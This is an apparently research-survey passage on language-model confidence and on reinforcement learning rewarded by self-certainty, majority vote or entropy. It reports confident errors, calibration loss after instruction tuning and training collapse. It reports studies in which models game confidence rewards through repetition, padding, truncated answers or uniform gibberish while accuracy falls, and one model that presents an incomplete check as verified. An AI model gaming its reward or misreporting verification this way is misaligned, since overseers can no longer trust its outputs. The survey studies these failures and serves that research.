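Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model can estimate whether its own answer is correct. The model answers a question, then judges in a second prompt whether that answer is true. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "true", known as P(True). Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used semantic entropy to detect made-up answers, treating a wide spread of meanings among a model's sampled answers as a warning. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, credit that work with showing that semantic entropy reliably signals factual accuracy. The method is suited to errors that vary between samples but not to errors that a model repeats every time.

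In a large recent test, Sakai and colleagues also measured agreement among a model's answers. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer the 12,032 multiple-choice questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark 128 times each. They split each question's 128 answers into 16 groups of eight, and took the most common answer in each group as its vote. On 3,933 questions at least 12 of the 16 groups agreed, and the published accuracies imply that the winning answer was right on about 67% of these. On the other 8,099 questions it was right on 28%. Answers with high agreement were therefore right much more often, although about a third of them were false.

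On 55% of the questions, none of the 16 groups chose the correct answer, so no method of weighting their votes could have produced it. Giving more weight to groups whose eight samples agreed raised overall accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. P(True) did worse than agreement on this model, with an AUROC of 0.47, slightly below chance. Sakai and colleagues suspect that the reinforcement learning in Qwen3's training damaged this self-assessment, but they did not test this. The model's small size and the high sampling temperature may also have contributed.

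An AUROC over a whole test mostly compares answers to different questions, whereas GRPO compares rollouts for the same question. A model could be confident on easy questions, where all its rollouts are right, and less confident on hard ones, where all are wrong. Its AUROC would be 1, but its confidence would not help choose between rollouts for any single question.

*Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is an older study that comes closer to the comparison GRPO makes. It tested four dialogue models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each model had to base its reply on a given passage, and an automatic classifier counted the reply as hallucinated if the passage did not support it. Higher confidence was correlated with less hallucination in all four models. The correlations were weak, ranging from −0.067 to −0.265,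 so even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

Wan and colleagues then sampled five replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest average log-probability. For the smallest GPT-2 model, this raised the share of supported replies from 83.4% to 95.6% on one dataset and from 12.4% to 16.5% on another, so about five out of six of the most confident replies on the second dataset were still unsupported. In a few settings, selection made replies less faithful. The task may also favour confidence, since a reply that stays close to the passage is both likely and well supported, whereas a model answering from memory has no passage to follow.

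Some of the information in a model's confidence seems to come from familiarity with the subject. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies and tested them on people absent from the training data. A model with no information about a person should assign each possible birthplace or employer a probability equal to its overall frequency in the population. But as soon as the models began to learn facts about particular people, they also began to make overconfident false predictions about unseen people, without any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. They were still less confident about unseen people than about those in the training data.

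### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give false answers with high certainty to questions they can answer correctly. Ignorance cannot easily explain such errors. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to more natural prompts and checked more carefully whether the models knew the correct answers.

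*HACK* tested whether a model knew the answer to a question by showing it three worked examples, asking the question, and collecting six answers, one from greedy decoding and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. It counted the answer as known only if all six matched the reference answer. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B were tested on two standard sets of factual questions, and knew the answers to about two thirds of those in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions. Fewer than 6% of questions produced a mixture of right and wrong answers.

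The researchers then asked the known questions again with a different introduction. Some introductions were instructions to be accurate, some were worded like a message from a hesitant user, and one was a story about two students taking a hard test. Between 4% and 6% of the known TriviaQA answers and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions answers became false. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the first test, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

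To check that the models had the knowledge, they adjusted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this restored the right answer in 13% to 21% of the cases where the model had passed the knowledge test, compared with 5% to 7% where it had failed all six attempts. The difference supports the classification, although the adjustment did not restore most of the supposedly known answers.

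Both studies measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. They set each threshold for certainty at the value that best separated false answers from true ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. This choice was deliberately strict, because a threshold based on the natural proportions would have classed more of the errors as certain. Even so, in one test of Mistral-7B, an answer could count as certain with a first-token probability just above 0.5.

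In *HACK*, between 9% and 43% of errors exceeded these thresholds, depending on the model, dataset and measure. The earlier study found between 10% and 40%. These percentages cover only errors on questions whose answers the model knew, not errors due to ignorance or a learned misconception. Errors made with certainty were a much smaller share of all known questions. Mistral-7B gave false answers to about 9% of the Natural Questions items it knew, and about 40% of those false answers were certain by first-token probability, or roughly 4% of known items. The same calculation gives about 1% for TriviaQA.

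Instruction tuning shifted errors on known questions towards higher confidence. About 20% of Mistral-7B's errors on these questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In its instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B was about as confident in its errors as the smaller Gemma-2-9B.

High-certainty errors also recurred from one prompt to another more often than other errors. The researchers measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, high-certainty errors under different prompts had an average similarity of 26%, compared with 5% for equally large random samples of the model's errors. Random noise would not produce that difference, but most high-certainty errors did not carry over between prompts.

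The wording of a training question could therefore determine whether a confidence reward reinforces a true answer or a false one. If a model correctly and confidently answers "polar bear" to one version of a question, but just as confidently answers "Arctic fox" to another, training on the second version strengthens the false answer.

### What changes after instruction tuning

An instruction-tuned model is usually a base model trained further on example conversations and on preferences between responses. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. All models used greedy decoding. The paper measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. This ranks answers in the same order as their average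 log-probability, which one version of EM-RL rewards. The paper counted an error as confident if this mean was at least 0.95.

The table gives the main results for the base model and then the instruction-tuned one. The third column, calculated from the reported counts, is the percentage of all answers with confidence of at least 0.95 that were false.

| Model | Confident errors | False share of confident answers | ECE |
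|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The number of confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold, partly because the models gave more confident answers overall. Mistral-7B gave 2,475 answers with confidence above 0.95 before tuning and 5,499 after it, including more correct ones. But the share of these answers that were false also rose, from about one in 26 to about one in four.

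Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as false, so faulty grading cannot explain the result. One of these errors was the claim that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, which is by John le Carré. Confident errors were most common on subjects of low to moderate popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.

The exact counts are less reliable because the paper's tables disagree. The base LLaMA-3.1-8B model has 38 confident errors in the main table, 23 in a breakdown by benchmark, and 63 in a comparison of training stages. The main table also shows accuracy falling after instruction tuning, while the breakdown shows it rising. But for every model that appears in both tables, confident errors increase at least tenfold.

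Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models plain questions without the chat template, the standard formatting that marks the user's and model's turns. Removing the template eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors after tuning for Mistral-7B (errors fell from 1,630 to 864, compared with 63 for the base model), two thirds for Qwen3-8B (924 to 378, compared with 92) and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B (637 to 108, compared with 18). This casts doubt on their view that most of the increase comes from changes in the models' weights.

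The tuned models still made between 4 and 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions, so formatting does not explain the whole difference. The test also does not separate the two causes cleanly, because the base models' prompts included two example questions with answers and the tuned models' prompts included none.

Token rankings suggest why resampling rarely finds the correct answer on obscure subjects. When tuned Mistral-7B made confident errors on PopQA, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 in its vocabulary, compared with 6 on TriviaQA. At rank 42, the correct answer seems much less likely to appear in a rollout and be reinforced, especially when the wrong token already has most of the probability.

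### Why agreement fails among the most confident answers

Huang and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 confident errors by the tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B models and resampled each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The same false answer persisted for 68.4% of Mistral's errors and 72.3% of Qwen's. Resampling produced the correct answer only 7.1% of the time for Mistral and 5.9% for Qwen.

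These errors persist partly because of how they were selected. A four-token answer with a geometric mean probability of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.81, so most samples would repeat it whether or not it was true. A temperature below 1 makes repetition even more likely. The finding confirms that these errors are stable, but stability is almost guaranteed when a model gives a false answer such high probability.

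Selecting only confident answers also makes it harder to tell true from false, even with a good measure of confidence. Take 300 invented answers from a perfectly calibrated model:

| Confidence | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.96 | 96 | 4 |

Over all 300 answers, the AUROC is 0.81. Within the last row it is 0.50, because the 96 correct answers and the four false ones have the same confidence. The 0.81 comes mostly from comparing sure answers with unsure ones, and the selection removes those comparisons. Real confidence scores above 0.95 vary, but only within a narrow range.

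In this setting, Huang and colleagues compared 500 confident correct answers with 500 confident errors for each of the two models. Agreement among ten samples separated them barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. Persistent errors alone don't explain such low values. If each answer had either persisted or not, and every correct answer had persisted, the AUROC would have been about 0.65. Under the same simplification, the reported values imply that only about 75% of the correct answers persisted, barely more than the errors.

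The mean token probability did better on the same answers, with an AUROC of 0.661 for Mistral and 0.723 for Qwen. Ten samples are too few to reliably distinguish probabilities that are both close to 1. An answer with a total probability of 0.96 will appear in all ten samples 66% of the time, and one with a total probability of 0.99 will do so 90% of the time.

The agreement results need replication because the paper's statistics are inconsistent with them. For Qwen, the paper reports that agreement could reach a true-positive rate of 95% with no false positives. That would require an AUROC of at least 0.95, but the paper reports 0.516. It also reports an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in instruction-tuned models. That difference measures the effect of tuning only if both values cover the same range of confidence.

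Even the better scores helped little. Of Mistral's answers scored above 0.95, 74.6% were correct, and discarding the least confident fifth raised this to 77.7%. For Qwen, the same step raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%. In a test on LLaMA-3-8B, voting over ten samples removed only 6.8% of confident errors, and none of the five methods tested removed more than 8.3% while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

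The models' internal activations held more information about whether an answer was correct than their output probabilities did. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a Mistral-7B model that had undergone further preference training, to separate its confident correct answers from its confident errors. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 near the final layer. In *HACK*, similar classifiers also caught confident errors more consistently than abstention rules based on uncertainty did. But training these classifiers requires answers already labelled true or false, which confidence-driven self-training does not need.

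### Errors that persist when the prompt changes

Resampling keeps the prompt fixed, so it can miss errors that depend on how a question is presented. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the prompts for 16 older open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, they reordered the answer options or the worked examples, or paraphrased the text. They counted an answer as consistent if two randomly chosen prompts had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice.

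Overall accuracy hardly changed between prompts, but individual answers often did. On Med-HALT, a medical test, Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% under every arrangement but changed its answer to 60.5% of questions at least once. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its answer to only 31%. On a question about treating a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, the base Llama3-8B model chose different drugs when the order of the options changed, while the instruction-tuned version always chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy.

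Whether errors persisted across prompts depended on the subject. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, did persist. Errors on the medical benchmark Med-HALT were mostly unstable and looked more like guesses. Checking for agreement across samples or prompts could therefore expose many of the medical errors but few of the misconceptions. This matches the theoretical example's distinction between an unknown fact and a misconception.

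Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether four common detection scores distinguish correct from incorrect answers, and consistent from inconsistent ones. For each comparison, they averaged each score over the two groups of answers for every model, then tested whether the two averages differed systematically across the 16 models. On the three benchmarks they examined most closely, the scores distinguished consistent from inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 tests at the 5% level, but correct from incorrect answers in only six of 12, and in none of the four on TruthfulQA.

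They conclude that such methods detect consistency, not correctness. That is somewhat too strong, since half the tests for correctness did find a difference. They acknowledge that averaging discards much of the information in individual scores. A significance test also does not measure how well a score separates individual true answers from false ones. But the failure on TruthfulQA is what one would expect if models repeat misconceptions consistently and with high confidence.

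### What scores for released models can reveal

The models in these experiments have at most 30 billion parameters, so the error rates may not apply to the largest commercial systems. Public tests cover those systems. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining, and Humanity's Last Exam compares accuracy with the confidence the model states in words. But these scores reflect the combined effect of the pretraining data, every later stage of training, the prompt and any instructions about when to abstain. Stated confidence can also differ from the token probabilities or sample agreement that a confidence reward uses.

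Tülu 3 made more confident errors after each stage of post-training. Its developers published the intermediate versions, and Huang and colleagues tested four versions on their 22,267 questions. The base model made 63 confident errors. The number rose to 258 after fine-tuning on example responses, to 621 after preference training with DPO, and to 852 after a final stage that rewarded correct answers. Confident correct answers also became more common, but the false share of all confident answers grew from about 4% to 13%.

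Each version started from the previous one, so the sequence does not show what any stage would have done alone. None of the stages used a confidence reward. A high rate of confident errors in a released model therefore does not indicate that its developer rewarded confidence, nor does a low rate show that such a reward would be safe.

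## Experiments on mathematics and other reasoning tasks

Researchers isolate the effect of a confidence reward by training two copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding one for confidence and the other for correctness. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems because a program can check the answers. The accuracy of the copy rewarded for confidence usually rises quickly at first, often about as fast as that of the other copy, but later falls while its reward keeps rising. Researchers still disagree about what causes the early gains and how much of the later fall can be avoided.

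### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, using the same algorithm with each of three rewards. They tested the resulting models with greedy decoding on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (harder competition problems), LiveCodeBench (writing working programs) and CRUXEval-O (predicting a given program's output).

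| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correctness | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On mathematics, rewarding the majority answer worked practically as well as rewarding correct answers, and rewarding self-certainty came close. Self-certainty did best on programming, which none of the runs had trained on. Zhao and colleagues think this is because it rewards the whole response and not just the final answer.

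The other methods also improved scores at first. Agarwal and colleagues reported that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters performed as well when trained with EM-RL as when trained with correctness rewards on 60,000 labelled examples. In Li and colleagues' tests, RLSC raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining, by 21 percentage points in at most 20 training steps. EMPO raised the same model's average over several mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%. Prabhudesai and colleagues reported that RENT improved models from three families on mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

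TTRL produced a result that sharpening each question separately can't explain. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites the original figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The most common of 64 answers was right on 66.4% of the problems before training and 85.2% after. Even a single response was right more often after training than the vote of 64 had been before. If training had only made the model certain of the answer it initially gave most often to each problem, accuracy would have stopped at 66.4%.

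Part of the early gain has little to do with reasoning. Intuitor raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%, but the model can hardly have learned arithmetic from problems without answers. Zhao and colleagues note that it produced repetitive text at first, so training probably helped it use ability it already had.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with rewards from Intuitor and EM-RL, then sorted its responses to MATH500 by whether the answer was right and whether it appeared in the required format.

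| Training steps | Right, in the required format | Right, in the wrong format | All right answers | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 | 235 |

A grading program that requires the format would have counted 28 more right answers after 20 steps, although the number of right answers regardless of format had fallen by two. (The paper's text gives 235 right answers at step 40, but that is the number of wrong ones.) Those 28 problems amount to nearly six percentage points, close to the seven-point gain from Intuitor on the same benchmark with the same model. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts and grading software, but it suggests that some published gains come mostly from better formatting.

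### The decline

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote, with 32 rollouts per problem, for long enough to see whether the gains lasted. They used three training datasets and tested the model on recent competition problems outside all three. At its best, the method roughly doubled the model's initial accuracy with each dataset. With MATH or with older problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it matched training with a correctness reward. With DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the correctness run's final performance, and then collapsed.

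The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped at the same point. The collapsed model wrote a string of nearly random tokens and then gave the same final answer to almost every problem. This response receives the full reward because all 32 rollouts agree. Ding's model of coupled questions predicts this kind of collective failure. The same collapse happened on MATH when training continued beyond two passes through the data. Majority-vote training strengthens whichever behaviour dominates a model's samples, including refusals.

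Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy start to fall much sooner. With self-certainty or either EM-RL reward, it generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, in some cases below its starting level. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving throughout training.

He and colleagues tested whether poor settings caused the collapse. They varied the sampling temperature, update batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five confidence rewards. Some choices delayed collapse considerably, but nearly every setting led to it. When they combined everything that had helped, majority-vote training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through DAPO. They call collapse inevitable, which goes further than their evidence, since most of the tuning used one model with 1.7 billion parameters and their own runs on very small datasets didn't collapse.

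### How each reward fails

The five rewards that He and colleagues compared fail in different ways, which follow from their formulas. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO in every run and tuned the settings separately for each reward.

Models trained with self-certainty or majority vote as the reward declined gradually. They did not collapse within one pass through the data, and they kept the highest accuracy on the test problems. A majority vote scores only the final answer, so the model gains no reward by changing how it writes individual tokens. He et al. suggest that self-certainty is less aggressive than rewarding probability directly because it measures distance from the uniform distribution.

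When trained with response probability as the reward, as in RLSC, the model learned to skip the working and give very short answers, because this reward favours short responses. If each token has probability 0.95, a 50-token solution is 13 times as probable as a 100-token one.

The two EM-RL rewards produced repetition instead. They average over the tokens of a response, so a model can raise its score by adding tokens that are easy to predict. For example, if a 100-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.5, appending 100 repeated tokens with a log-probability of −0.01 each raises the average to about −0.26 without improving the solution. Averaging is the usual remedy for the bias towards short responses, and He and colleagues recommend it for the probability reward, but here it rewarded padding.

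Gradual failures can also end with accuracy at zero. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's mean self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero. The apparent stability of self-certainty in He and colleagues' runs therefore depends on the settings, the model, or both.

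One response from Lu and colleagues' tests shows that the model's checking had become confident but no longer caught errors. The problem required the divisors of 284. The model computed 284/2 = 142 but left 142 out of its list, then enumerated and verified the incomplete list several times. Its mean self-certainty was 101.6, compared with 93.7 at the best stage of training.

Zhang and colleagues offer a related explanation. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" often come at points where the next token is uncertain, so rewarding low entropy discourages them. In Qwen3-1.7B their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps of self-certainty training. At first this shortens rambling solutions that would have run out of space before reaching an answer. Later the model sticks with its first idea. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, though. In Qwen2.5-3B the frequency of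 these words had already fallen from 0.007 to 0.004 by step 20, when the number of right answers had barely changed.

### Training on one problem at a time

Averages over a dataset don't show whether training corrects errors or only strengthens what the model already preferred. To test this, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems drawn at random from MATH500. Each run lasted 100 epochs with eight rollouts per update, and the reward was the average log-probability of the response. They recorded whether the greedy answer was right and whether the rollout with the highest reward was right.

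In 22 of the 25 runs, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong throughout, and the model grew more confident in it. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. Whether the most confident rollout was correct usually explained the outcome. That rollout was right most of the time on the two corrected problems and alternated between right and wrong on the problem where the answer became wrong. It was almost always wrong on the problems where the model became surer of an error.

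This agrees with the sharpening theorem but adds a qualification. The reward compares whole sampled responses, so a right answer that greedy decoding misses can still receive the highest reward if the model is most confident in the responses that reach it. Three changes in 25 problems are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 31%.

More surprisingly, He and colleagues found in a second experiment that training the model to be surer of a false answer to one problem improved its answers to others. They chose six problems on which the most confident rollout was mostly wrong and trained on each of them separately. They then tested two problems that none of these runs had included, and the answers to both went from wrong to right.

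The two test problems were the same two that the model had learned to solve when it trained on them directly. Its most confident responses to them were therefore already mostly correct, so any training that made it follow its confidence more closely might have been enough to fix its answers. The experiment shows that such transfer can happen, but not how often, or how many unseen problems went from right to wrong in the same runs. It also doesn't distinguish better reasoning from better formatting, which Zhang and colleagues' counts suggest is a large part of early improvement.

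He and colleagues then tried a larger version, selecting 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of majority-vote training, all 32 majority answers were still wrong, but scores on two outside competitions had improved.

### Why wrong votes can improve other answers

Wilson and colleagues explain such transfer by the effect that problems in a batch have on one another. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so its answer to one changes mostly because of training on the others. In the models they measured, with batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but they calculated that the majority-vote update would still raise the probability of a correct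 response on 82% of them.

What matters on this account is whether the errors add up. Suppose a fraction ε of the B problems in a batch has a wrong majority answer. Let R be the size of the misdirected part of the update relative to the update that correct answers would give. Then

R² = ε · (s_e²/s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error and of the correct update for one problem. ρ_e measures how closely the errors for different problems point in the same direction, and ρ_g measures the same for the correct updates. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), they partly cancel, while the correct updates reinforce one another.

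For Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues measured ρ_g at about 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was right. Suppose the majority vote is wrong on 30% of problems and s_e equals s_g. If the errors are unrelated, the misdirected part of the update is 21% as large as the correct update in a batch of 256 problems and 7% as large in a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as well aligned as the correct updates, the figures are 35% and 31%, so enlarging the batch hardly helps.

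The measured errors were almost unrelated, with an alignment of 0.0002 to 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. Wilson and colleagues also compared the directions of the majority-vote and correctness updates directly. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine between them was about 1 on all five models, so they pointed the same way, although the uncertainty for the two Llama models extends down to about 0.93. Reversing 30% of the correctness rewards at random left the direction intact, but reversing the same share by a single rule, which marked down the longest correct responses and marked up the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. Rewarding confident responses also produced updates that deviated measurably from the correct direction.

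This is the best available answer to the claim that wrong votes must make a model worse, but it has limits. The comparison excluded problems on which all 16 rollouts were right or all were wrong, which left 164 of 256 problems in the main batch. When every rollout is wrong, a correctness reward produces no update, whereas a majority vote can still reinforce the most common error. The agreement was also measured one update at a time. Over a full run, training on correct answers gave better results, so small differences must accumulate. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote training to fail on widely held misconceptions, where errors are shared, and on problems repeated often enough for their errors to build up.

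### Other models and science questions

Most of the early successes used Qwen models, and contamination may account for part of them. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen and Llama models, using problems in mathematics and science (physics, chemistry and biology). Training on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Training on the majority vote brought lasting improvement only to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra mathematical pretraining and improved in both subjects. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science, then collapsed after about 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

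The failures occurred even though the selection of problems should have favoured these methods. Rahman and colleagues used correct answers to discard every problem that a model solved in none of 16 attempts, which removed many of the cases where a vote has no chance of being right.

Further training of a failing model changed the outcome. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning, after which it benefited substantially from majority-vote training. The benefit was modest when they used only the worked solutions, and there was none when they used the same mathematical text followed by final solutions without the reasoning. A model's preparation thus seems to matter more than its family.

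He et al. reached a similar conclusion from the timing of collapse. They trained seven models on majority-vote rewards, using settings chosen to speed up failure, and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards agreed with the correct answers. This took between 14 and 195 steps, and models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The step count is a promising diagnostic, but seven models are too few to establish a general rule.

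Zhang and colleagues found that base models with high entropy gained most and instruction-tuned models hardly at all. When they blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the gains largely disappeared if the initial entropy was below about 0.45. In experiments by He and colleagues, however, base models had higher entropy but collapsed sooner. A base model improves quickly early in training because it has more entropy to reduce, but its weaker preferences for correct answers give it less protection against collapse later.

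Lu and colleagues compare methods on eight mathematics and four science benchmarks. They trained all models on MATH alone. The table gives average accuracy. For every method except their own (SIF), it uses the training checkpoint that performed best on held-out problems.

| Model | Before | Self-certainty | Majority vote | SIF, at the end of training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
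| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

Even at its best, self-certainty barely improved the Llama model. The science results depended heavily on the type of question. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Intuitor raised accuracy from 12.9% to 30.6% on TheoremQA, which tests applying theorems, but only from 38.8% to 39.9% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. No method, including training with correct answers, changed the ScienceQA score by even two percentage points. Training on mathematics problems seems to help with science questions that require calculation, and much less with those that mainly require knowledge.

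### Delaying or preventing collapse

Training on very few problems is the simplest protection against collapse. In He and colleagues' 600-step majority-vote runs on subsets of DAPO, training was stable on 128 problems or fewer and collapsed on 512 or more, which is the contrast Ding set out to explain. It held in all three repetitions on subsets of 32, 128 and 512 problems. Measured by KL divergence, the run on 32 problems also moved the model about half as far from its starting point as the run on 512.

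This favours test-time use, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer. When He and colleagues trained a model on the 40 problems of one competition, its accuracy rose and then levelled off, and it also improved on a different competition. Shafayat and colleagues found the same pattern with 30 AIME problems. They suggest that the model's answers to a small set of problems soon become unanimous, which leaves a majority-vote reward nothing to train on. Training brought a limited improvement over taking a vote among the untrained model's samples, which takes less compute.

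Stable answers can still be wrong, and the 32 firmly held errors support Wilson and colleagues' warning about repeated problems, although the damage didn't spread.

Another remedy is to set the labels before training. Shafayat and colleagues stored the untrained model's majority-vote answers and used them as the labels throughout. Training stayed stable and performed about as well as ordinary majority-vote training at its best. The stored labels contained the same initial errors, so wrong labels alone can't explain the collapse. The collapse apparently requires a reward that changes with the model, so that the reward can keep rising as the model's answers agree more.

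Rahman and colleagues' experiments with false labels support this. They replaced some correct answers with each model's own most common wrong answer, the kind of error that voting produces. Qwen models kept most of their gains on mathematics and science when up to 70% of the labels were false. Llama models began to do worse at 50%. On mathematics, the Llama models also fitted the false labels nearly as fast as the true ones.

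Choosing easier problems helps too. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO problems with the largest majorities, training remained stable for three passes and performed nearly as well as training on the whole dataset with a correctness reward. Selecting problems this way requires no correct answers. For early stopping, correct answers to a held-out 1% of DAPO were enough to identify a good stopping point, where performance on the other tests was also near its peak.

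Lu and colleagues' SIF is meant to make the reward more discriminating. It ranks each response's tokens from most to least self-certain and averages their self-certainty in ten windows. One response beats another if it is more certain in at least eight windows, so high confidence in a few places is not enough. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others. SIF excludes very short responses from the comparison.

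On Qwen3-1.7B, SIF reached 76.4% on held-out problems at step 40. A simpler rule that rewarded the two most confident responses peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. A run that discarded 40% of the responses at random and kept Intuitor's reward ended at 15.1%, so training on fewer responses doesn't alone explain SIF's advantage. But late in training, 73.3% of the responses SIF kept were correct, only slightly more than the 71.1% in the full batch.

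SIF also outscored training on correct answers with both Qwen models. It is not obvious how SIF could teach a model more about correctness, since it never uses the correct answers. The comparison may have used a weak version of training on correct answers, or habits such as longer working may raise scores on these benchmarks. SIF outlasted Intuitor, but this is weak evidence of stability because Intuitor had collapsed by step 80 in these tests, whereas He and colleagues' most stable run failed at 1,000 steps.

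### From wrong answers to false claims

A model can get a mathematics benchmark question wrong without holding a false belief. It may have made an arithmetic slip, run out of space, or put a right answer in the wrong format, as 31 of the responses in Zhang and colleagues' first count did. When a model ends up producing gibberish or repetition, its score falls to zero, but the score doesn't measure how many false statements a user would take seriously. The divisor example is closer to a hallucination, because the model presents an incomplete list as verified.

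The gains on reasoning tasks are harder to carry over to factual recall than the failures are. Algebra problems share methods, so training on one can improve a model's answer to another even when the training label is wrong, but training on one person's birthday doesn't help the model recall someone else's.

In these experiments, a model could become more confident in nearly all its answers while getting fewer of them right, and the reward reflected only the rise in confidence. The same can happen with factual questions, because the formulas for self-certainty and majority vote are not specific to mathematics.

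## Experiments on factual answers

The best evidence that training on confidence can reduce hallucination comes from studies that measured confidence in individual claims rather than whole responses. Researchers split long answers into factual claims, estimated how sure the model was of each, and trained it to prefer answers whose claims it was more sure of. The share of false claims usually fell. Sometimes the models got more facts right, and sometimes they mainly said less, so correct and false claims need to be counted separately.

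### Biographies scored claim by claim

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained two early open models from Meta, Llama-1-7B and Llama-2-7B, to write short biographies and answer medical questions. For the biographies, they chose 355 well-known people and kept 59 for testing.

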